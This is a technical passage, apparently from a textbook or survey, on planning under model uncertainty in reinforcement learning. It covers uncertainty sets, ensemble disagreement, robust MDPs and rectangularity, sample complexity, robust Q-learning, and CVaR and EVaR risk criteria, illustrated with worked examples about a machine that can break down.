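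A Bayesian alternative to these sets is the smallest region around the posterior mean that contains 95% of the posterior probability. For the machine, a uniform prior and the same 100 days of records give a range from 0 to 6.1%. Running hard is worth 64.5 at the top of that range, so an operator who plans for the worst case now runs hard.

Most of that difference comes from the L1 formula rather than the prior. The formula is loose for rare events because it allows for as much sampling error when the breakdown chance is 2% as when it is 50%. A classical 95% interval designed for counts of this kind stops at 7.0%, which also favours running hard. A Bayesian set helps more when the prior contains real knowledge. Petrik and Russell found that their Bayesian sets gave much tighter estimates than L1 sets in an inventory problem where they knew the shape of the demand distribution, but only slightly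 better ones in a standard test problem with an uninformative prior.

Both kinds of set are also larger than necessary because a confidence region gives a valid lower bound on the return of every policy at once, while the operator needs a bound for only one. In a small test with five next states, the bound from either kind of region never exceeded the policy's actual return, although the 95% guarantee allowed this in 5% of cases. Petrik and Russell's alternative method builds each set around the values that matter for the chosen policy, and its bound exceeded the actual return in the allowed 5% of cases. On complete decision problems, however, even this method's bound never exceeded the actual return, so it was still too cautious.

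The method works because a set of models that omits the true one still gives a valid bound if it includes a model at least as bad for the chosen policy. To evaluate running the machine hard, the operator could replace the whole range with a single model in which the machine breaks on 6.1% of days. Under the uniform prior, there is a 5% probability that the true chance of a breakdown is higher than that.

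Transitions that never appear in the records need separate attention. Suilen and colleagues note that planning methods often assume that all models in the set agree on which transitions are possible. In their experiments, Petrik and Russell shrink the L1 sets by treating transitions missing from the data as impossible. Doing this for the machine could be a serious mistake. If the machine breaks on 0.5% of days, 61% of 100-day records will contain no breakdowns, and an operator with one of those records would plan as if it could never break.

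### Neural networks that disagree

Counting fails when the state is a camera image or a list of joint angles, because the same state almost never occurs twice. Engineers instead fit several neural networks to the same records, starting each from different random weights and sometimes giving each a different resample of the data. The networks should agree where records are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, which makes their disagreement a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures it as the average squared distance of the N predictions fₘ from their mean f̄:

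u(s, a) = (1/N) Σ ‖fₘ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Suppose five networks estimate the daily chance of a breakdown at 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 8%. The mean is 4% and the standard deviation, the square root of u, is about 2.1 percentage points. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more cautious measure, the largest difference between any two networks, which is 6 points here.

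Ideally, the networks would be random draws from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over models after updating on the data, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2020) proposes a small change that brings the networks closer to this. Each network is given its own target weights, drawn at random from the prior, and training penalises it for moving away from them. Where the data are informative, they outweigh the penalty and the networks' predictions agree. Elsewhere, the networks stay near their separate targets.

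Pearce and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with normal distributions, this ensemble has the right mean but generally too little variance. With a single parameter, their result reduces to

ensemble variance = posterior variance × (posterior variance / prior variance)

If the data cut the variance to a quarter of its prior value, the ensemble shows only a quarter of the remaining variance, or half the correct standard deviation. The ensemble's variance is exactly right when the data give no information about a parameter, or when parameters are perfectly correlated, so that a change in one can fully compensate for a change in another. Pearce and colleagues argue that large networks partly meet these conditions, and on small problems their ensembles looked very similar to exact Bayesian answers.

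An engineer who simulates an episode should use the same network throughout, just as the machine's breakdown rate stays constant. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that drawing a new network at every step loses the dependence between steps.

### How well disagreement tracks real error

Recent measurements suggest that disagreement is better at ranking errors than at measuring their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compared predictions from a published ensemble of five networks with ten recorded 20-second episodes of a four-legged robot moving. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Disagreement also ranked errors better than the number of steps ahead did.

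But the errors were far larger than the ensemble's disagreement implied. If its standard deviation had been the right size for normally distributed errors, 68% of them would have fallen within it, but only 4.6% did over the 100 steps. The standard deviation needed to be 6.6 times larger at one step and 31 times larger over 100 steps, so a single multiplier can't correct it at every horizon. Separate multipliers for each horizon restored the 68% figure, but large errors were still more common than in a normal distribution, with only 84% of errors within two standard deviations instead of 95%.

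One cause was that the published code, when simulating episodes, averages the five networks' predictions at each step and feeds the average back to every network, so their differences never accumulate. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. The networks were also too alike, since each shared 89% of its parameters with the others. When he trained his own models and tested them on episodes not used in training, three fully separate networks covered 48% of errors, compared with 42% for five that shared parameters. The separate networks also had more parameters in total, so this comparison may overstate the benefit of independence.

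Singh tested one robot with one gait and did not train a policy, so the effect of the undersized spread on a policy is unknown. His results still matter for anyone who uses an ensemble as a list of plausible models. The ensemble can help identify which predictions to distrust, but the truth will often lie outside the range of its members' predictions.

Away from the training data, disagreement can fail even to rank predictions by their error. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared disagreement with prediction error for a simulated running cheetah. In one family of five networks, the rank correlation was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task. With random actions it was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Policy search tends to move towards actions where the model is wrong. The operator most needs a guide to the model's error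 for those actions, but disagreement may be least useful there.

Disagreement was still informative in the two other types of model that Vakalis tested, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 across a range of starting situations and actions. A formula combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking in the first type of model but slightly worsened it in the other two.

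*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives theoretical support for using disagreement away from the data, with conditions under which it cannot vanish there. When these conditions hold, the networks can't all make the same wrong prediction, but they may still not disagree most where their errors are largest, and under random actions they did not.

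### What a small ensemble cannot say

Engineers often use only a few networks because adding more has little effect on average performance. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried one, three, five and seven networks on four simulated robot tasks. A single network did worse, but the larger ensembles showed no obvious difference, so the later experiments used three.

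Three may be enough for a good average prediction, but it is far too few to describe the tail. Suppose an engineer draws N models independently from some source and tests a fixed policy in each. If the real environment comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1. The chance that it is worse for the policy than every model tested is therefore

1/(N + 1)

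This is 17% for five models and 0.4% for 240. Ensembles fitted to the same data can do worse because their members are not independent draws and may share an error. The list is also likely to miss uncommon models. If a disastrous model like the tenth in the table makes up 10% of the source, five random draws miss it 59% of the time.

The rule also requires choosing the policy without looking at the test models. A policy trained on five models has adapted to them, so its worst result among those five is too optimistic an estimate of how it would do on new ones. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore train the policy on some of their sampled environments and test it on the rest. They know each test environment only through recorded episodes, so they first calculate a cautious lower bound on the policy's return in each. They then bound the probability that the policy's return in a new environment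 will fall below a stated level.

The calculation is simpler when the engineer can measure each return exactly. Suppose a share ε of all possible environments are worse than some level. The chance that N independent tests all miss them is (1 − ε)^N. After five tests, the engineer can be 95% confident only that at most 45% of environments are worse than the worst one tested. That limit falls to 5% after 59 tests and 1.2% after 240. An engineer can also set aside the worst few tests, as Schnitzer and colleagues do, which raises the guaranteed return but also the probability that the actual return falls below it.

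More draws only help with environments that the source can produce. The engineer could simulate a million flights in winds of up to 10 metres per second and learn nothing about a flight in winds of 20.

### Signs that the set is wrong

The engineer can detect an ensemble whose members are too alike by checking their predictions against records not used in training. If the errors fall outside the ensemble's spread much more often than they should, as in Singh's test, the spread is too narrow. Training the networks separately may help, but it cannot correct an assumption built into all of them. For example, if every network is built with a constant chance of breakdown, but the machine's real chance rises with wear, then with enough data the networks will learn nearly the same wrong model.

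If the ranges are too wide, the policy resembles the most cautious option available, and its real returns always exceed the guaranteed level by a large margin. The engineer can widen the ranges in small steps and note where the chosen policy changes. For the machine, it changes at a breakdown rate of 7.4%, so the operator can focus on whether higher rates are credible.

The most serious failure is a true environment that is worse than anything in the set, and Bayesian updating can hide it. Suppose the operator considers only breakdown rates of 2% and 20%, equally likely at first, while the true rate is 40%. Ten machines run hard for a day and five break. By Bayes' rule, the odds are now more than 36,000 to one for 20% over 2%, so the operator becomes nearly certain of a wrong model. The odds between the two models don't reveal the error, but the operator can detect it by checking the 20%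 model against the data, since five or more breakdowns in ten would happen only about 3% of the time at that rate.

Given that result, the operator should add higher rates to the list before planning again. But the check depends on having records from the relevant conditions. A fault that appears only after 300 days of hard running would not show up in a one-day trial.

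## Planning against the worst model when the states can be listed

With two policies and one uncertain number, the operator can find the policy with the best worst case by hand. A machine with 20 states and three actions in each has about 3.5 billion policies, too many to score one by one in every plausible model. Robust MDPs avoid this search by putting the worst case inside the Bellman equation, so a computer can work on one state at a time.

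A robust MDP keeps the usual states, actions and rewards, but each state s and action a comes with a set U(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state. The planner chooses a policy. An imaginary opponent, usually called nature, then picks distributions from these sets to make the policy's expected return as low as possible. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, set out the method in early versions of their 2005 papers. The best return the planner can guarantee satisfies

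V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimum.

### One step of the calculation

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the planner has two actions. Action a earns 1 and leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0. Action b earns 0.5 and always leads to a state worth 9. Without any uncertainty, a is better:

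a: 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10) = 9.1

b: 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6

If the opponent can move up to 0.1 of the probability between a's two next states, it moves all of it to the worthless state, and a's value falls to 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10) = 8.2. Action b has only one possible next state, so it is still worth 8.6 and becomes the better choice. Action b is better whenever the opponent can move more than about 0.056.

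This result assumes that the opponent cannot change where b leads. If the opponent could also divert b to the worthless state 10% of the time, b would be worth 7.8 and a would again be the better choice. Extra uncertainty changes the plan only when it affects some actions more than others.

With more next states, the computer must solve a small optimisation problem to find the minimum. Suilen and colleagues describe a quick method for sets that give each probability a range. Suppose an action leads to states worth 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities of 0.1–0.3, 0.2–0.5 and 0.4–0.6 respectively. The computer gives every state its lower limit, which uses 0.7 of the probability, then assigns the remaining 0.3 to the worst states first. The state worth 0 gets another 0.2, which brings it to its upper limit, and the state worth 5 gets the last 0.1. The lowest possible average is therefore 0.3 × 0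 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.5.

For a set defined by an L1 distance, the algorithm finds the worst model by moving probability equal to half that distance from the best next states to the worst one. Nilim and El Ghaoui prefer sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For these sets, the problem reduces to minimising a function of one variable.

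They also warn that setting a separate range for each probability can describe statistical error badly and lead to very cautious policies. Suppose 20 next states appear equally often in 457 records. A 95% interval for each probability is about 0.05 ± 0.02, so the opponent can raise ten probabilities and lower the other ten, moving a total probability of 0.2. The L1 set for the same records lets the opponent move only about 0.14, even though its 95% guarantee covers all 20 probabilities at once and each interval's guarantee covers only one.

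### From one step to a full plan

Robust value iteration is ordinary value iteration with the new equation. If the machine's breakdown rate under hard running is between 2% and 20%, the opponent always picks 20%, because a broken machine has a value of 0. Over the first three rounds, the value of a working machine rises from 0 to 10, then 17.2, then 22.4, and hard running is the better action each time. On the fourth round gentle running becomes better, by 26.15 to 26.12, and remains so as the value rises to 60. Each round adds one day to the plan, so hard running is the better choice for a machine with three days left to run.

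The values converge because each round shrinks any error. If two guesses at the value function, U and W, differ by at most D in any state, then their worst-case averages for a given action also differ by at most D. Under the probabilities that are worst for W, the average of U is at most D higher than the average of W, and the lowest average of U can be no higher than that. The same holds with U and W swapped. Choosing the best action doesn't widen the gap, and discounting then multiplies it by γ.

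With γ = 0.9, the distance from the true solution falls at least tenfold every 22 rounds. There is only one solution, because a round would have to bring two different solutions closer together while leaving both unchanged. Nilim and El Ghaoui stop once no value changes by more than (1 − γ)ε/(2γ) in a round, which ensures that the resulting policy's guarantee is within ε of the best possible.

The equation lets the opponent pick new probabilities every time the machine runs, although the real breakdown rate is constant. Iyengar proves that this does not change the worst case for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, because the opponent's best reply is to pick the same probabilities every time. A policy that learns from experience can do better against a constant rate, but robust value iteration does not search over such policies.

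The extra computing is modest. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states and ten actions, ordinary value iteration took 4.7 seconds and robust value iteration took 8.8, each in about 150 rounds. With 2,000 states, the times were 136 and 650 seconds. Software has since improved greatly. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2025) reports a solver that handles a million states in under a minute and can bound its remaining error at any point in the calculation. It accepts many kinds of uncertainty set, including those defined by ranges or L1 distances.

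### What rectangularity assumes

The robust Bellman equation requires that the opponent's choice at one state and action not restrict its choices anywhere else. Real uncertainty often violates this assumption, which researchers call rectangularity because it makes the full set of models a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

Suppose a drone has to fly along a valley and back. A wind that helps on the way out hinders it on the way back, so the outward leg succeeds with probability θ and the return leg with probability 1 − θ, where θ is between 0.3 and 0.7. The chance of completing both legs is θ(1 − θ), which is lowest at either end of the range:

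0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

A rectangular set allows 0.3 on both legs, as if the wind turned round to oppose the drone each time. The worst-case chance of completing the trip becomes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If a completed trip is worth 100 and staying at home is worth 15, the drone should fly, since the true expected value of flying is at least 21. Under the rectangular set, the worst-case value of flying is only 9, so the drone stays at home. The error compounds over repeated trips. For three round trips in a row, the rectangular figure is nearly 13 times too low.

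The rectangular figure is still a valid lower bound, because the larger set contains every real possibility. But it can be far too low, even for a chance that is known exactly. In an example that Iyengar takes from the economists Epstein and Schneider, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is one third. But a rectangular opponent can assume there are no blue balls when working out the chance that the ball isn't green, which gives 1/3, and then assume there are 60 when working out the chance that a ball that isn't green is red, which also gives 1/3. Multiplying the two gives a worst-case chance of red of 1/9.

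In return, rectangularity removes the reversals that Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to. The planner works backwards from the last decision, so a plan that is best at the start is still best at every later step.

Whether the assumption is reasonable can depend on timing. Iyengar compares routing cars with routing data. Traffic may well have changed by the time a car returns to the same junction, so it makes sense to treat the two visits separately. But data can return to the same point in a network before conditions change.

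### Linking the opponent's choices

A milder version of the assumption lets the opponent link its choices for different actions in the same state, but not across states. The opponent must also commit before seeing which action the planner takes. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, two destinations are worth 100 and 50. One action reaches the worse destination with probability x, and the other reaches the better one with probability x, where x is between 0.1 and 0.9. An opponent who sees the action can limit the planner's expected value to 55 for either action. If the opponent must commit first, the planner can choose between the actions by tossing a fair coin, which gives an expected value of 75 for any x.

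Ou and Bi (2024) note in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that these state-by-state sets generally give less cautious policies. A drawback is that the best policy may have to randomise, as in the coin toss.

Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues worked out how the problem's difficulty depends on these links. The table gives their results for convex sets (sets that contain every mixture of their members), as Suilen and colleagues report them. It assumes discounted returns and an opponent who keeps to one choice throughout.

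| The opponent chooses separately for | Best policy | Finding a policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Each state and action | One fixed action per state | Polynomial time |
| Each state | May randomise, ignores history | Polynomial time |
| Nothing, because choices are linked across states | May randomise and use history | NP-hard |

Ou and Bi prove that the general problem is hard by turning a logic puzzle into an MDP, as Bagnell and colleagues had done in 2001. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "x or not y". In a simple version of the idea, which needs no actions, the MDP picks a clause at random and checks its terms one by one. The episode ends with no reward if a term is true, and the agent receives 1 if every term is false.

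The opponent sets the truth values and tries to bring the expected return down to zero, which is possible only if all the clauses can be true together. Finding the worst case therefore solves the puzzle, and no known method solves all large puzzles of this kind efficiently. A rectangular opponent can make x true in one clause and false in the next. That makes the calculation easy, but the worst-case return is then zero even when the puzzle has no solution.

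Some linked problems are practical to solve, even though the general problem is hard. The drone's operator can try 41 values of θ, from 0.30 to 0.70. But ten linked parameters with 41 values each would have about 10¹⁶ combinations.

A list of complete models, such as an ensemble of simulators, has the same difficulty, because the opponent must choose one model and keep it. Nilim and El Ghaoui point out that a separate list of K distributions for each state and action multiplies computing time by only about K. But if the planner splits complete models into such lists, the opponent can combine pieces of different models. With two models of a system that has ten state–action pairs, the opponent can form 1,024 combinations, only two of which were on the original list.

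Vineet Goyal and Julien Grand-Clément proposed a linked set that keeps the planning problem easy to solve. In their model, the next-state distribution for each state and action is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors, which many states share. The opponent chooses each factor separately, and the version with the lowest average value is worst for every state that uses that factor. A computer can therefore find the minimum one factor at a time.

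For the same reason, the opponent would have made the same choice in every state anyway, so sharing a factor hardly restrains it. The model can't represent a wind that helps the drone on one leg and hinders it on the other. But it lets the operator pool records from many states to estimate a few factors, which allows a smaller set.

### How much data a robust plan needs

The planner has to estimate the nominal model before placing a set around it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a robust policy needs more data than an ordinary one. They assume a simulator of the nominal model that can draw a next state for any state and action. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, finding an ordinary policy within ε of the best takes about

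SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

draws in total, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a robust policy, ε measures the gap in worst-case value instead. If the set allows a total variation distance of σ, so that the opponent can move up to σ of the probability at every state and action, the number of draws is about

SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε²)

This data requirement equals the ordinary one when σ is at most 1 − γ and is smaller when σ is larger. With an effective horizon of 100 and σ = 0.2, learning the robust policy takes a twentieth as much data as learning the ordinary one. Shi and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

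Robust planning needs no extra data here because a robust policy is easier to learn. If an opponent can move a fifth of the probability to the worst state at every step, the planner can gain little from events more than about five steps ahead. It therefore has less to learn about the distant future, but its policy also makes less use of that future.

The answer changes when the set uses the χ² divergence, which measures each change relative to the nominal probability:

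Σ P₀(s′) (1 − P(s′)/P₀(s′))² ≤ σ

Here P₀ is the nominal distribution. When σ is about 1, learning a robust policy takes 1/(1 − γ) times as much data as learning an ordinary one, or 100 times as much when the effective horizon is 100. Shi and colleagues' upper and lower bounds match only near this value of σ. Elsewhere, the gap between them depends on the horizon.

Rare transitions help explain the difference. With two possible next states and σ = 1, the χ² opponent can raise a probability p to p + √(p(1 − p)). A transition with probability zero stays impossible, but one with probability 1 in 10,000 can rise to about 1%. The planner must therefore determine whether a disastrous transition is rare or impossible, which takes tens of thousands of draws. If the opponent can instead move 0.01 of the probability in total variation, the disaster's probability can reach about 1% in either case, so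 the planner doesn't need to distinguish the two.

To choose between total variation and χ², the operator has to decide whether a transition that never appears in the records could happen in reality. If it could, that is a reason to choose total variation, because its set covers the transition and the χ² set does not. Needing less data is a poor reason. If the operator has good grounds to rule the transition out, total variation may give up return to protect against an impossible event.

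### Learning a robust policy one step at a time

Q-learning is a standard method that needs no model. It keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for every state and action, and adjusts one entry after each observed step. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, give a robust version. They assume that at each step, with probability R, the opponent can replace the normal transition with any other. Their formula is written for costs, but for rewards the update is

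Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ(1 − R) V(s′) + γR min V ]

where η is the step size, V(s) is the largest Q value in state s, and min V is the lowest value of any state. The method needs no more memory than ordinary Q-learning. Wang and Zou prove that it converges to the best robust values if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and that it does so as fast as ordinary Q-learning up to a constant factor. The number of steps required still grows in inverse proportion to how often the learner visits the rarest state–action pair. They also report much higher rewards than ordinary Q-learning when the training environment differs from the one used for testing.

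The last term in the update is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The robust policy is therefore the one that ordinary Q-learning would find with the discount factor reduced from γ to γ(1 − R). With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.81, which cuts the effective horizon from ten steps to about five.

The robust learner therefore takes less care of the machine. An ordinary planner stops running it hard once the breakdown rate exceeds 7.4%, but the robust learner continues up to 15.6%. The opponent can break the machine on 10% of days even under gentle running, so running it gently protects it less. This policy is the best one against that opponent, but the opponent is the wrong one for an operator who is unsure only about hard running. The uncertainty set needs to be wider for actions the operator knows less about.

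### Is the worst case too cautious?

Robust MDPs are often seen as too cautious. For example, if the machine's operator plans for a 20% breakdown rate but the true rate is 2%, the operator loses 29% of the possible return.

Iyengar's early tests suggest that the loss from planning robustly can be smaller. He generated three random problems with 100 or 200 states, in which the planner had to decide when to stop a process and collect a reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policies earned about 15% less than the ordinary ones in the estimated model, but their worst case was more than 2.5 times as good. He attributes this to the two kinds of policy differing in only a few critical states. The comparison favours the robust policies, because Iyengar measured the worst case over the same sets he had used to plan them. He also calls the results preliminary.

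The simplest answer to this objection is to use a smaller set of models, built from more data or shaped around the chosen policy. In the example with actions a and b, the planner returns to a once the data limit the possible shift to less than 0.056. A smaller set helps less when the planner assumes the worst case for many small errors at once.

Suppose a delivery route has 100 stages, and the operator estimates the average time for each at 10 minutes, with a standard error of 1 minute. A rectangular set that allows two standard errors at each stage has a worst case of 1,200 minutes. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is 10 minutes, so allowing two standard errors for the whole route gives 1,020 minutes. The rectangular set therefore allows 200 minutes for error, ten times the 20 minutes allowed for the route as a whole.

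Linking the stages removes most of this excess but makes planning computationally hard again. One compromise gives the opponent a budget for the whole episode, as Chow and colleagues do for CVaR, and treats the remaining budget as part of the state. The planner can then still work backwards, but with a larger table of states.

Another reply is to put weights on the models without claiming to know the weights exactly. Ou and Bi describe distributionally robust MDPs, which Xu and Mannor introduced in 2012. In these MDPs, the transition probabilities are random, and the opponent chooses their distribution from a permitted family. Under some assumptions, the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP, so it is practical to solve.

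For example, suppose the planner is at least 80% sure that no more than 0.02 of a's probability will shift, and allows for a shift of up to 0.1 otherwise. Action a is worth 8.92 after the small shift and 8.2 after the large one, so its lowest possible average is 0.8 × 8.92 + 0.2 × 8.2 = 8.78. That beats b's 8.6, although b wins if the planner considers only the largest shift. Action a stays ahead at any confidence above about 56%, so the 80% figure doesn't have to be exact.

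## Controlling the tail of the return over many steps

An operator who knows the model exactly can still get a low return by chance. To guard against this, the operator can maximise the CVaR of an episode's return, which is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. This is harder than maximising the mean because the best action in a state can depend on the rewards the agent has already collected.

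Suppose a job has two stages. The first is pure luck and earns 0 or 100 with equal probability. In the second, the operator either takes a guaranteed 20 or gambles on an even chance of −30 or 90, which averages 30. These options are the same whatever happened in the first stage.

| After earning 0 | After earning 100 | Possible returns | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 20, 120 | 70 | 20 |
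| Gamble | Gamble | −30, 70, 90, 190 | 80 | 20 |
| Safe | Gamble | 20 (half the time), 70, 190 | 75 | 20 |
| Gamble | Safe | −30, 90, 120 (half the time) | 75 | 30 |

An operator who maximises the mean always gambles, so they don't need to remember the first stage. The plan with the best CVaR gambles only after a bad start. An episode that starts with 0 ends up in the worst half whether or not the operator gambles, so only its average return matters, and gambling has the higher average. After a good start, the gamble could lower the return to 70, which would put that episode in the worst half too. A policy that ignores the first stage has a CVaR of at most 20.

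The operator may also abandon the best plan partway through. Suppose the first stage earns 0 and the operator recalculates the CVaR of the remaining return, again with α = 0.5. The gamble now has a CVaR of −30 and the safe option 20, so the operator switches to the safe option. An operator who always replans this way follows the first row of the table and gets a CVaR of 20 instead of 30. Researchers call this time inconsistency, and Rigter considers it the main drawback of applying a risk measure to the whole return. An agent that learns the full distribution of returns for each action has the same problem if it picks the action with the highest CVaR in each state.

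### Remembering what has been earned

In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published a remedy that adds the running return to the state. It uses the earlier formula for CVaR, in which CVaR is the maximum, over all targets b, of b minus 1/α times the expected shortfall below b. For a fixed b, the planner only has to minimise the expected shortfall, which is an ordinary planning problem once the state records how much more return the agent needs to reach b.

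With a target of 100 in the two-stage job, an operator who has earned 0 gambles, because the gamble falls short by 130 or 10, an average of 70, while the safe option falls short by 80. An operator who has earned 100 plays safe, because only the gamble could bring the total below the target. The expected shortfall over the whole job is 35, which gives a CVaR of 100 − 35/0.5 = 30.

The planner must also search over targets. Here any target from 90 to 120 gives 30, but every target from 20 to 70 gives 20, so a search that starts at 40 and takes small steps finds no improvement. Once the operator commits to a target, replanning does no harm. The inconsistency came from recalculating the CVaR halfway through, which amounts to changing the target.

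Tracking the running total requires a larger table. If the operator runs the machine from the earlier sections for 30 days, earning 0, 6 or 10 a day without discounting, the total can take up to 151 values. If rewards can be any number, the planner has to round them. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) report in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that researchers have considered the approach inefficient in practice because the running return is continuous.

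*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) adds that the method finds the best policy for only one tail fraction α. That seems too harsh, because α affects only the choice of target. A planner who keeps the whole table can pick a new target for another α without planning again.

With α = 0.25, for example, the best target in the two-stage job is 20. To reach it, the operator must choose the safe option after a bad start but can choose either option after a good one. Two plans therefore tie with a CVaR of 20, although their means are 70 and 75. Rigter shows that such ties can occur in MDPs and gives an algorithm that finds the policy with the highest mean among those with the best CVaR.

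### Exponential utility and entropic value at risk

An exponential score removes the need to remember past earnings. For a chosen degree of caution β, it is

−(1/β) ln E[ exp(−βG) ]

If the agent has already earned e and will earn X more, then exp(−β(e + X)) = exp(−βe) × exp(−βX). The factor exp(−βe) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The planner can therefore work backwards through the original states, multiplying where it would normally add.

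The simplification rules out some useful plans, such as gambling only after a bad start. In the two-stage job, the operator always gambles if β is below about 0.0057 and always plays safe if β is higher. Discounting also complicates the method because it shrinks later rewards, which makes the agent less cautious about them. With γ = 0.9, the effective β after ten steps is about a third of its starting value, so the best action can depend on the time as well as the state.

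The entropic value at risk (EVaR) lets the operator specify a tail fraction instead of β:

EVaR(π) = max over β of { −(1/β) ln( E[ exp(−βG) ] / α ) }

The planner can solve the exponential problem for many values of β and keep the policy with the best result.

Like CVaR, EVaR is an expected return against an opponent who changes the probabilities, but EVaR limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions to at most ln(1/α). The opponent can therefore put more probability on one terrible outcome than under CVaR, and EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α.

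The plan that gambles only after a bad start has a 25% probability of losing 30. With α = 0.5, the CVaR opponent can raise that probability to 50%, and the EVaR opponent can raise it to about 81%. The plan's EVaR is about −4, so an operator who maximises EVaR plays safe after a bad start and scores 20.

### Measuring risk afresh at each step

Another way to remove the inconsistency is to apply the risk measure separately at every step. The Bellman equation becomes

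V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ CVaR of V(s′) ]

In the two-stage job with α = 0.5, the planner always plays safe because the safe option has a CVaR of 20 and the gamble has a CVaR of −30. A bad start makes up the worst half of first-stage outcomes, so the plan's value is 20. The plan still looks best at every later step, and Rigter notes that the best policy under this approach doesn't need to remember the past. But the CVaR that the operator originally wanted to maximize is 10 points lower than it could have been.

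Applying CVaR at every step gives a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set. At each step, the opponent can multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α, regardless of what it has done before. With α = 0.5, it can double the probability of a bad step ten times in a row, making that sequence 1,024 times as likely. If CVaR is applied to the whole return instead, the opponent can at most double the probability of the sequence.

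Rigter illustrates the difference with two successive fair draws that lead to four possible costs. The average cost over the worst half of episodes is 3, but applying CVaR with α = 0.5 at each step gives 4, the cost when both draws go badly. He warns that the step-by-step criterion can be much more cautious and is harder to interpret. For the machine with a 2% daily breakdown rate, using α = 0.05 at each step means planning as if the daily breakdown rate were 40%. Running the machine gently is better when α is below about 0.27.

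### Sharing one budget across the steps

Chow and colleagues showed that optimizing CVaR is equivalent to planning against a limited opponent. This opponent is much less harsh, because its limit of 1/α covers the whole episode. In the machine example, optimizing CVaR protects against an error in the assumed breakdown rate.

If an opponent raises the breakdown rate from 2% to a constant 40%, a breakdown on the first day becomes 20 times as likely, and the probability of a later breakdown grows by a smaller factor. These increases are within the limit of 20 for α = 0.05, so the expected return of running hard is at least its CVaR at that α, about 17, for any breakdown rate up to 40%. At 40% the expected return is 21.7. When the same fault can occur several times in an episode, the multipliers accumulate, so CVaR at the same α protects only against smaller errors in the fault rate.

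Chow and colleagues turned this equivalence into a planning method. It keeps a risk level in the state, starting at α. When the opponent multiplies the probability of a next state s′ by ξ(s′), the level there becomes αξ(s′). For a fixed policy,

CVaR at level α = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) [ CVaR at level αξ(s′) from s′ ]

where each ξ(s′) is at most 1/α and the new probabilities sum to one.

In the two-stage job with α = 0.5, the opponent doubles the probability of a bad start, so the risk level after a bad start is 0.5 × 2 = 1. CVaR at level 1 is the mean, so the gamble is the right choice. The operator who replanned with α = 0.5 used the wrong level. Risk levels always lie between 0 and 1, which makes them easier to divide into a grid than an unbounded running return. The approach also seemed to give the best policy for every starting α at once.

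### The counterexample

In 2023 Hau and colleagues showed that Chow and colleagues' method can choose the wrong policy. Chow and colleagues had published a proof that the method was optimal, and other researchers had built on it for years. In the two-stage job, the method does give the right plan and the right CVaR of 30.

In their example, half the episodes earn 200 with no decision to make. The other half reach a decision with three options. The following payoffs reproduce the values they report. Doing nothing earns 0, a small gamble earns −100 or 400 with equal probability, and a large gamble earns −600 a quarter of the time and 600 otherwise. The table gives the CVaR of the whole return, including the episodes that never reach the decision.

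| Tail fraction α | Nothing | Small gamble | Large gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | **0** | −100 | −200 |
| 0.5 | 0 | **50** | 0 |
| 0.75 | 67 | 100 | **133** |

With α = 0.5, the method predicts a CVaR of 100 and chooses either to do nothing or to take the large gamble. Both have a true CVaR of 0, while the small gamble has a CVaR of 50.

The error arises because the method lets the planner choose an action after seeing the opponent's choice. Let y be the new probability that the opponent gives to reaching the fork, which in this example is also the risk level there. Doing nothing has the highest CVaR at the fork up to y = 0.5, and the large gamble does above 0.5. Since the planner can switch between them depending on y, the opponent can do no better than y = 0.5. The predicted value is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 = 100.

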